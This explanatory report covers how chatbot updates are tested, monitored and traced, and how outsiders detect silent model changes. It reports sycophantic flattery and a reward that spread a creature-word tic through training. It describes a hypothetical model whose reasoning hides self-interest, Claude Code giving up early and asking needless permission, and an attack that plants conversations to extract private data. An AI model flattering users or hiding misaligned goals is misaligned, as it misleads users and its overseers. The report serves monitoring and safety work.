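Some effects appear only after repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. People who used the sycophantic model felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people.

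The difference in social satisfaction is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs confirmation. A test could usually detect a difference of this size with about 390 people per group. A real update would probably change behaviour less than the experiment's instructions did. If the effect were a quarter as large, the test would need about 6,300 people per group, which is still feasible for a large company. The company would also have to keep the groups separate for weeks and ask about life outside the product, because ratings of individual replies would have given the opposite result.

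Three weeks may still be too short to detect dependence. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts and interviews with 18 users of AI companions, which found that emotional reliance could deepen gradually. Posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness and depression than posts by comparison groups. Such a study can't easily separate the app's effects from the problems that led people to use it, but a long randomised test could.

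### When the test group hides the problem

A random sample includes vulnerable users, but the average may not show how an update affects them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. Suppose such people make up 2% of a chatbot's users, and an update raises the share of them who report a bad week from 20% to 30%. If nobody else is affected, the overall figure rises from 20% to 20.2%, and detecting that takes about 630,000 survey answers per version. Surveying only the vulnerable users would take about 290 per version. The company would have to identify them, perhaps through a voluntary survey, which raises privacy questions.

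Early stages can also leave some groups out entirely, for example if a company starts with only English speakers. The experiments by Cheng's team and by Naveed and Fain have a similar limit, since all their participants were in the United States and the experiments were in English.

Overlapping experiments can hide a fault that appears only when two changes are combined. Suppose a new model and a new system prompt each work well alone, but together they spoil 20% of replies. The company tests each change on an independently chosen random 10% of users. Only a tenth of the people with the new model also have the new prompt, so the model's test shows 2% spoiled replies, compared with 20% once everyone has both changes. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. A company with many teams may find that too slow, but it can still record each user's combination of changes and test the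 final combination before full release.

### What it costs to go back

Rolling back a chatbot doesn't undo everything the new version did. The new version's replies remain in users' conversations, and the restored model receives them as input when a user continues one. Anything the chatbot stored in memory may remain too. Some users will also miss the withdrawn version.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two unpopular changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Both changes took away behaviour that people had grown used to, though neither was a rollback.

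| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Given the timing, the updates probably caused much of the change in mood on the forums, but the figures don't measure how many users were distressed. People who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and the researchers classified words, not medical conditions. The mix of people posting may also have changed. If 20 of a forum's 100 posts are negative and 20 new complaints arrive, the negative share rises from 20% to 33% without any earlier poster changing their mind. GPT-5's launch also included a router fault, so some of the anger may have been about bad answers.

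The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of an even more selective sample, 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. The study found that users mourned GPT-4o much as people mourn a friend. OpenAI brought the model back after the protests but later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

Withdrawing a new version at an early stage does less harm because fewer people have had time to become attached to it. A long soak period increases the harm to the test group, who may spend weeks getting used to the version before losing it. Telling testers at the start that the version is temporary could help, although it might also change how they rate it.

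Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed how people's relationships with chatbots should end. Their recommendations include advance notice and a gradual "sunset mode", according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. Those measures suit a planned retirement, but a company can't give weeks of notice before rolling back a chatbot that is encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

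## What do developers watch after release, and how do they trace a fault?

Once every user has the new version, the developer no longer has a control group to compare it with. The developer has to notice faults in production traffic, the real requests and responses of the released system, and then work out which of many changes caused them. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources for *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They found that tools usually detect problems and send alerts automatically, while people choose what to measure and investigate the causes.

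### What a useful log records

A log is a running record of what a system did. To trace a bad answer, engineers need to know which version of each component produced it. This invented record is for a chatbot that told a user about a train that doesn't exist.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 June, 18:42 |
| Model | Version 7, in use since 12 May |
| System prompt | Version 41, in use since 2 June |
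| Harness | Version 311, released that morning |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.99, medium reasoning effort |
| Server pool | B |
| Experiments | None |
| Tool calls | Timetable search, stopped after 2 seconds with no result |
| Feedback | Thumbs-down, with the comment "there is no 21:15 train" |

The tool call shows that the search timed out, so the model probably answered from memory. The engineers then group the day's records by harness version. In every server pool, searches failed 1% of the time under version 310 and 9% under version 311. One change in version 311 cut the search time limit from ten seconds to two. When the engineers rerun the request with the old limit, the search succeeds and the answer is right, so they restore that limit.

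The tool call in the record shows the engineers that searches were failing, which distinguishes this case from other made-up facts. The harness version shows them which release to examine.

A version number helps only if it changes whenever the system prompt does. Software can also calculate a fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if even one letter does. The calculation has to skip parts that normally vary, such as the date. When outdated instructions got into Grok's prompt in July 2025, the fingerprint would have stopped matching the approved one at the first request.

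Engineers can't use logs to separate the effects of two changes that always occur together. If version 311 had gone out with a new model, to the same users at the same time, every record would show both changes or neither. The engineers would have to test each change separately.

Producing a single record is also harder than it appears from the table. The app, the harness, the search tool and the model may run on different machines, each with its own log, so engineers need a shared identifier for each request to match the log entries. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logging among the main obstacles to monitoring. Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers, from data preparation to the application people use. None of their 94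 sources covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

### What each signal can miss

Developers need some sign of a fault before they search the logs, and it can come from users, who are good at noticing problems nobody thought to measure. One detailed report can contain the exact prompt and answer that engineers need. Anthropic said that users' examples helped it isolate the serving faults of 2025.

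Reports and ratings are less useful as statistics. Suppose users click thumbs-down on 0.2% of replies, and a new fault spoils 1 reply in 1,000. If 5% of the people who get a spoiled reply click thumbs-down because of it, the rate rises only to 0.205%. Asking more people for feedback may not help much. A participant in one of NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. People may also rate a bad answer highly if they enjoy it, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

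Automated graders can catch problems that users don't report. A company can have a language model read a random sample of each day's conversations and flag, say, excessive praise. But a grader checks only for the behaviour described in its instructions, and it often has no correct answer to compare a reply with. It might accept the 21:15 train because the reply is confident and the time is plausible. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable reference answers as a barrier to monitoring.

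Developers can easily track errors, waiting times and refusals for every request, but these measurements can miss a fault that produces a fluent wrong answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) claims that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond errors and waiting times, though it offers no survey to support this. Refusal rates are also ambiguous, because if refusals double in a week, the model may have become too cautious, or more people may have asked for something prohibited.

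A company can remove that ambiguity by sending a fixed set of test prompts to its live servers every hour. The prompts stay the same, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the system. Anthropic promised similar continuous tests after its 2025 serving faults.

Live tests can miss a fault if they don't trigger it. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model, there was about a 55% chance that at least one of 100 test prompts would have reached the wrong servers. Raising that chance to 95% would have taken about 373 prompts, and a misrouted prompt might still have got a good answer. Short tests would also have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break.

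Developers can also count words and topics. This doesn't require judging whether a reply is good, so it can reveal a change that looks harmless in any single conversation. But it is hard to know what to count. A company that compared the frequency of 50,000 words in two identical versions, using the usual 5% significance level, should expect about 2,500 false alarms. With millions of replies, it could use a much stricter threshold, but it would still find many real changes that don't matter, such as more mentions of football during a tournament.

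### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete public account of how a developer traced a change in behaviour to training. Several generations of its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and no test score fell.

The first clue came from users, who complained after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. Staff then began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider the increases alarming at the time. It hasn't published the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell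 how often a typical user would have seen either word.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings and found that one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 80 per 1,000, while the other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 1 per 1,000. To make this comparison, the company must be able to match each response to its personality setting.

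Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful with language, which partly explained why it mentioned goblins. But the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening it. Its staff used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, checking how each reward signal scored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" and those without. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

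OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the datasets were independent, a neutral reward would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, which would also affect how strongly training encouraged the habit.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of the mentions were in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but the model had learned to use the words in other answers too.

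Later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI described a loop in which the model wrote more answers that mentioned creatures, and some of those answers became examples for a later stage of training, in which the model learns by imitation. When staff searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

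The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is good but indirect, and OpenAI wrote only that it "suggests" this. OpenAI could have tested the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but it reported no such experiment.

#### Why GPT-5.5 still had them

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Although OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's withdrawal.

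Once a reward has shaped a model's weights, removing its effect is much harder than editing a prompt and may require further training. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would not have solved the problem, because that model had the habit too. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them there. It also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

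OpenAI measured the first rise in November but found the main source only after a larger rise several months later. The delay would have been much more serious if the habit had been dangerous. If OpenAI had compared personality settings in November, it might have found the link to Nerdy before it began training GPT-5.5. The company says the investigation led to new tools for auditing behaviour, but it hasn't described them.

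### How to find a fault without reading conversations

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins without reading much of what users had written. Other faults are harder to understand without seeing the conversation. During Anthropic's 2025 investigation, its privacy rules kept engineers from examining some of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. Anthropic asks users to report bad answers with a thumbs-down in its apps or the /bug command in Claude Code, which gives engineers examples to examine as well as a count of complaints.

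Engineers can trace some faults from technical records alone. In the August 2025 routing error, for example, a log of only each request's length and server name would have shown short requests going to the long-context servers.

For questions about content, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which has Claude read conversations so that staff don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

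1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
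5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to explore.

Tamkin's team tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it often. Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected problems when it launches new capabilities. It also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam.

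The 94% figure is for identifying topics, which is easier than noticing that Claude has become worse at handling them. For example, Clio could correctly label a group of conversations as "help with spreadsheets" even if half the formulas in them were wrong. Staff can ask about Claude's behaviour directly, but the results depend heavily on how they word the question.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations with a tool now called Anthropic Insights. Each group designed its own questions for about 250,000 conversations and received only the resulting categories and counts. Anthropic reported that some questions worked well on public chats but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can check the answers against the conversations.

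Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains one way Claude can overstate problems when it analyses conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even in conversations that went well. In the appendix's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Questions about harm need a "nothing notable" option, or the results will make harm look far more common than it is. The summaries can exaggerate too, because the instructions for writing them encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly.

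As with automated graders, these errors matter less when comparing two versions of a chatbot if the errors are similar for both. METR, one of the three outside groups, used a sample that spanned the release of a new Claude model to allow this kind of comparison.

#### Privacy rules can hide rare faults

Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems from exposure, but it also hides unusual faults. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a fault that appeared in only 30 sampled conversations would be left out of the results. Even when a group meets the minimum, engineers see only a summary, and they may need the exact prompt to reproduce the fault.

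Researchers disagree about how well the privacy protections work. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves by adding conversations designed to make it reveal other people's information. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats they targeted. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more conversations.

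Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack extremely difficult. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the company would take its sample, and enough of them would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the results of the 2026 studies, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not properly consider attackers who plant conversations, including people who know a study's design.

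This dispute is mostly about results that outsiders can see, because the attack works only if the attacker can read the summaries. A company that uses such a tool internally to look for faults takes a smaller risk. However, the Imperial researchers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which should improve privacy but will hide more rare cases.

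### How much do outsiders know about monitoring?

The NIST report is the closest thing to an official survey of monitoring practice. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from companies, universities, government and other organisations. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how often, and what to do about an anomaly. They wanted agreed baselines and limits on how far a system could depart from them before someone investigated. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" OpenAI's testers had faced the same problem with GPT-4o in April 2025.

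Rao and colleagues set out to record difficulties, so their report doesn't show how many companies have solved them. The evidence that monitoring tools work is also thin. Of the 78 sources in Naveed's review that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live production. Many of the 45 were product websites, which seldom include controlled experiments. But the review found that evidence on generative AI came mainly from such sources.

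None of this reveals much about the companies that make the best-known chatbots. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for example, is based on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on existing models, and it deliberately excludes people who develop the models.

An outsider judging a developer's monitoring would need to know at least its alarm thresholds, how much traffic it checks and how long it takes to detect a fault. The detection time depends on the other two. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are normally flattering, and an update raises this to 2.5%. The developer grades a random sample every day and sounds an alarm if the result is more than three standard errors above normal. This threshold produces a false alarm about once a year or less. If the developer grades 2,000 replies a day, it will take about nine days on average to detect the change. If it grades 20,000, it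 has a 97% chance of detecting the change on the first day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not give these figures for their chatbots in their accounts of the incidents covered here. OpenAI's severity threshold for its coding agents determines when staff review the agents' work, and it applies to a different product. Companies have a good reason to keep some thresholds secret, since people trying to misuse a chatbot could stay just below them. That reason is much weaker for flattery or stray Thai characters, because nobody is trying to get those past the company's checks.

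The dates in the companies' accounts mostly show how long a fault lasted, not whether or when an internal measurement first changed. The accounts also cover only faults that somebody noticed and the company chose to describe, so they can't be used to estimate how long a typical fault goes undetected.

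## Can users and researchers detect a change that nobody announced?

Outsiders can cheaply detect that the model behind a programming interface (API) has changed, but they can rarely tell what changed or whether users are worse off. They can't see the developer's logs or release history, so they have to infer changes from the model's answers. Their most sensitive methods work only on APIs, while most people use chatbots through an app.

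### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known early attempt is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, the models were given 500 prime and 500 composite numbers and told to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

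The test partly measured whether GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, so the lower score in June does not necessarily mean that it had become worse at mathematics. In June, GPT-4 ignored the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The gap between the versions shrank from 33 points to 9, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to write out its reasoning.

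GPT-3.5's improvement has a similar explanation. In March it tended to answer "No" and then correctly work out that the number was prime, but the researchers graded the first answer. In June it reasoned before answering.

The coding test had the same weakness. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, but a program passed only if it ran exactly as the model had written it, so a correct program with a stray line of formatting would have failed.

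These habits still mattered to customers. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the formatting would have caused errors. The company could have fixed that by removing the formatting, but if GPT-4 had become worse at programming, the company would have had to find another model.

OpenAI also openly offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots. Chen and colleagues showed that two versions with almost the same name could behave very differently, but not that OpenAI had secretly altered either one.

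### What one token can reveal

Running benchmarks often enough to catch an unannounced change is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which is to send the model a single letter, ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities it assigned to the leading candidates. Some APIs return these probabilities on request.

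Suppose the prompt is "x" and the model's developer retrains it slightly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Possible next token | Probability before | Probability after | Difference between the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 50% | 48% | 0.041 |
| + | 20% | 21% | 0.049 |
| y | 10% | 10.5% | 0.049 |

Someone who could see only the chosen tokens would need about 9,800 replies from each version to reliably detect the fall from 50% to 48%. A few replies are enough if they include the token probabilities.

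The probabilities do vary slightly between identical requests, for example with server load. The researchers therefore send the prompt several times before and after the suspected change, and average the logarithm of each token's probability. If ā and b̄ are the averages before and after, and m is the number of tokens, their measure of change is

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

In the example, S is about 0.046. To test whether ordinary variation could produce a value this large, software pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If random groups almost never differ this much, the model has probably changed.

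A prompt can reveal a change unrelated to its content. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters weights throughout it, which slightly shifts the probabilities for the next token even when the prompt is just a meaningless letter.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. AUC is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing.

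| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The one-token method's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, the one-token method reliably detected the loss of about 1 weight in 1,000. For reliable detection, the algebra questions required a loss of 1 in 16, and Model Equality Testing required a loss of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of retraining that makes much smaller changes to a model.

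#### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint was a particular model served by a particular company. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers might expect those models to be the most stable, since the published weights don't change.

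Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open models, so most of the changes would be expected there, but these companies also had a higher rate of change. Over the time the researchers watched, they detected about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year at the seven providers of open models, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. They detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

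No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, so they may have missed smaller ones.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, only 23% returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check more expensive.

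### Detecting a change from the text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, like "know" and "have" in the earlier rounding example, so repeated requests at temperature 0 return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even slight retraining will probably break the tie, and the model will then always give the same answer.

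The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these prompts and send each 50 times to record the usual mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the answers with the usual mix.

Suppose a user sends five prompts three times each, and the model normally gives one of two equally likely answers to each prompt. The three replies to one prompt will all match 25% of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. If it does happen, the model has probably changed.

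In tests on nine small open models, this method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text-only method had an AUC of 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year. The researchers also found near-ties on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Public records confirmed one of these. Together AI, a hosting company, had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The company had listed the switch in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept requesting the old model and received the new one.

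Neither method would have caught most of the incidents in the earlier sections. Both papers mention Grok's altered prompts as a reason for outside monitoring, but xAI altered the prompts of its bot on X, and these methods query an API. The Claude Code faults did not affect Anthropic's API either. The August 2025 routing fault affected requests to the model, but it affected so few at first that a daily check of 15 requests would probably have missed it.

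### A changed model is not always a worse one

These methods are meant to detect any change, including harmless or useful ones. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. To show that a model has got worse, outsiders have to measure the behaviour that matters to them.

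*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. The researchers used 14 opening messages and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. A grader looked for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In early October 2025, the researchers ran these conversations through the API with gpt-5-chat-latest, the name for the version of GPT-5 then used in ChatGPT. They compared their results with those from another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same model name in mid-August.

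In August, the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, the evidence comes from only 14 opening messages and two sets of tests.

OpenAI warns that the model behind its chat-latest name will change, so this change was not entirely hidden. But an auditor who tested the model in August would have had misleading results by October. A dated test still describes the version it tested, and GPT-4o's results did hold up, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can change so quickly. Still, such rapid changes mean that a safety result needs a date and should expire when the model changes.

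The researchers also compared the API with the ChatGPT app by copying messages into the app by hand. Human graders found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and it behaved slightly worse in the app. An outsider who monitors only the API can therefore misjudge what most users experience.

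#### When a behaviour test passes a worse model

A behaviour test can also miss a harmful change if it uses only one setting, as in Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice. This table shows how the share of acceptable answers about self-interest changed as the training data became more harmful, compared with a copy of the Qwen model retrained only on good advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
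|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no change until harmful answers made up 90% of the training data, but with reasoning off, the decline grew steadily as the share of harmful answers rose.

A one-token test would probably raise an alarm for every retrained copy, even the one trained only on good advice, which answered the self-interest questions about as well as the original. The original, that copy and several of the harmful ones would all pass a behaviour test with reasoning turned on. The cheap one-token test is therefore best used to prompt a fuller investigation, as Chauvin and colleagues also recommend.

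Kaplan's result also makes it harder to find the cause of a change. Suppose a company retrains a model and accidentally makes it more self-interested, but its reasoning keeps this out of its answers. Months later, the company shortens the reasoning to save money. Users would notice the problem after the second change, although the first had caused most of it. Nobody has shown this in a commercial chatbot. Kaplan used two small open models and retrained them badly on purpose.

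### What a customer's logs showed about Claude Code

Customers who use a product heavily can also use their own records as evidence. By early April 2026, many users were complaining about Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), they were swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to try to find out what had changed. The most detailed complaint was a post on Claude Code's GitHub page, which PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributed to Stella Laurenzo. She wrote that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering.

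Laurenzo analysed 6,852 recorded sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. According to TechRadar, her team counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and the count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards. The depth of Claude's reasoning fell by 67%, according to a report on Longport. Laurenzo also found that Claude had begun to edit code without first studying it. Paxton writes in *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget* that this shift coincided with a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% to 100% in about a week.

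Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that Claude still reasoned as before and only the display had changed. He said the transcripts saved on users' computers no longer contained the reasoning, which had probably affected the analysis. Claude itself had done that analysis. A Hacker News commenter quoted a line from the report in which Claude Opus 4.6 said it had produced the report from its own session logs. Cherny suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

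Anthropic published its postmortem about two and a half weeks later. This table compares the two accounts.

| Laurenzo's analysis | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse at complex work since February | Confirmed three harmful changes, the first on 4 March |
| Reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February | Listed no harmful change before March, though Cherny said two changes in February would have affected reasoning depth |
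| The decline coincided with the hiding of Claude's reasoning | Cherny said that this affected only the display |
| Signs of giving up early appeared after early March | Fits the lower default reasoning effort, and later the bug that deleted earlier reasoning |

Laurenzo was right that the product had got worse and to suspect that Claude was reasoning less. Her logs were a less reliable guide to the cause. She published before the length limit was introduced on 16 April, so it couldn't have contributed to the decline she reported. She also couldn't easily have found the deletion bug from her logs, because it removed reasoning that they no longer showed.

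The February decline remains unexplained. One of the February changes Cherny mentioned was adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 and lets the model decide how much to reason. A reader who replied to a later comment by bcherny took it to describe a bug that gave some tasks too little reasoning. The postmortem doesn't mention such a bug. Anthropic may have judged it minor or considered it separate, or the reader may have misunderstood the comment.

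The logs also had no control group. Laurenzo's team was doing real work, so its tasks may have become harder between January and March. The team could have ruled this out by giving Claude Code the same few tasks every week. A count that rises from zero is also weak evidence of a change unless the team ran the same check throughout.

Anthropic had disclosed one of the three causes, the lower default effort. Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to this change and said Anthropic had introduced it quietly, but a company spokesperson pointed out that it was in the changelog. A customer investigating a sudden decline should therefore read the release notes before analysing thousands of sessions.

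### What customers can do

Customers who build products on a model can pin its version by requesting one exact version instead of a general name that the developer can redirect to a newer model. There is some evidence that pinned versions stay the same. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the 6 August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Pins to a specific model version can expire or change. A Claude Code update from Anthropic switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to the general name "fable". The switch was immediate on the Pro and Max plans, but on Team and Enterprise plans it happened only after the customer's organisation allowed it. Users could switch back by entering the full version name. Another update added a warning for when a requested model is out of date or the software has automatically replaced it with a newer one.

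Pinning a model also doesn't prevent changes to the harness or the serving stack. A Claude Code user who had chosen Opus 4.6 by name would still have had the deletion bug.

Customers can also protect themselves by testing an update before accepting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework with three parts. A "production contract" states what the customer's product needs from the model. A regression suite tests each kind of risk separately, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update for review if any result breaks the contract. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, the gate requires more than 95% of database programs to pass their tests, all data to be in the right format, and no security violations.

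They tried parts of this on seven Claude models, running 25 prompts three to five times each. Login and database code was mostly stable across the models, but output varied more on tasks that required data in a strict format. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information that the prompt had not requested. Either change would break software that expected the old format, even if the new model were better overall.

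The trial was small, and Chishti and colleagues entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, where they couldn't see exact version numbers. Most of their comparisons were between models with different names, so the results are better evidence for testing before an upgrade than for catching silent changes. The researchers also chose their pass marks by intuition and did not test whether the gate would have prevented failures in a working product.

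The researchers found one possible silent change, but the evidence for it is weak. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they thought this suggested a hidden change to Anthropic's infrastructure. If Sonnet 4 always had an 80% chance of passing each run, it would still pass all three runs one day and fail at least one of three the next about 25% of the time.

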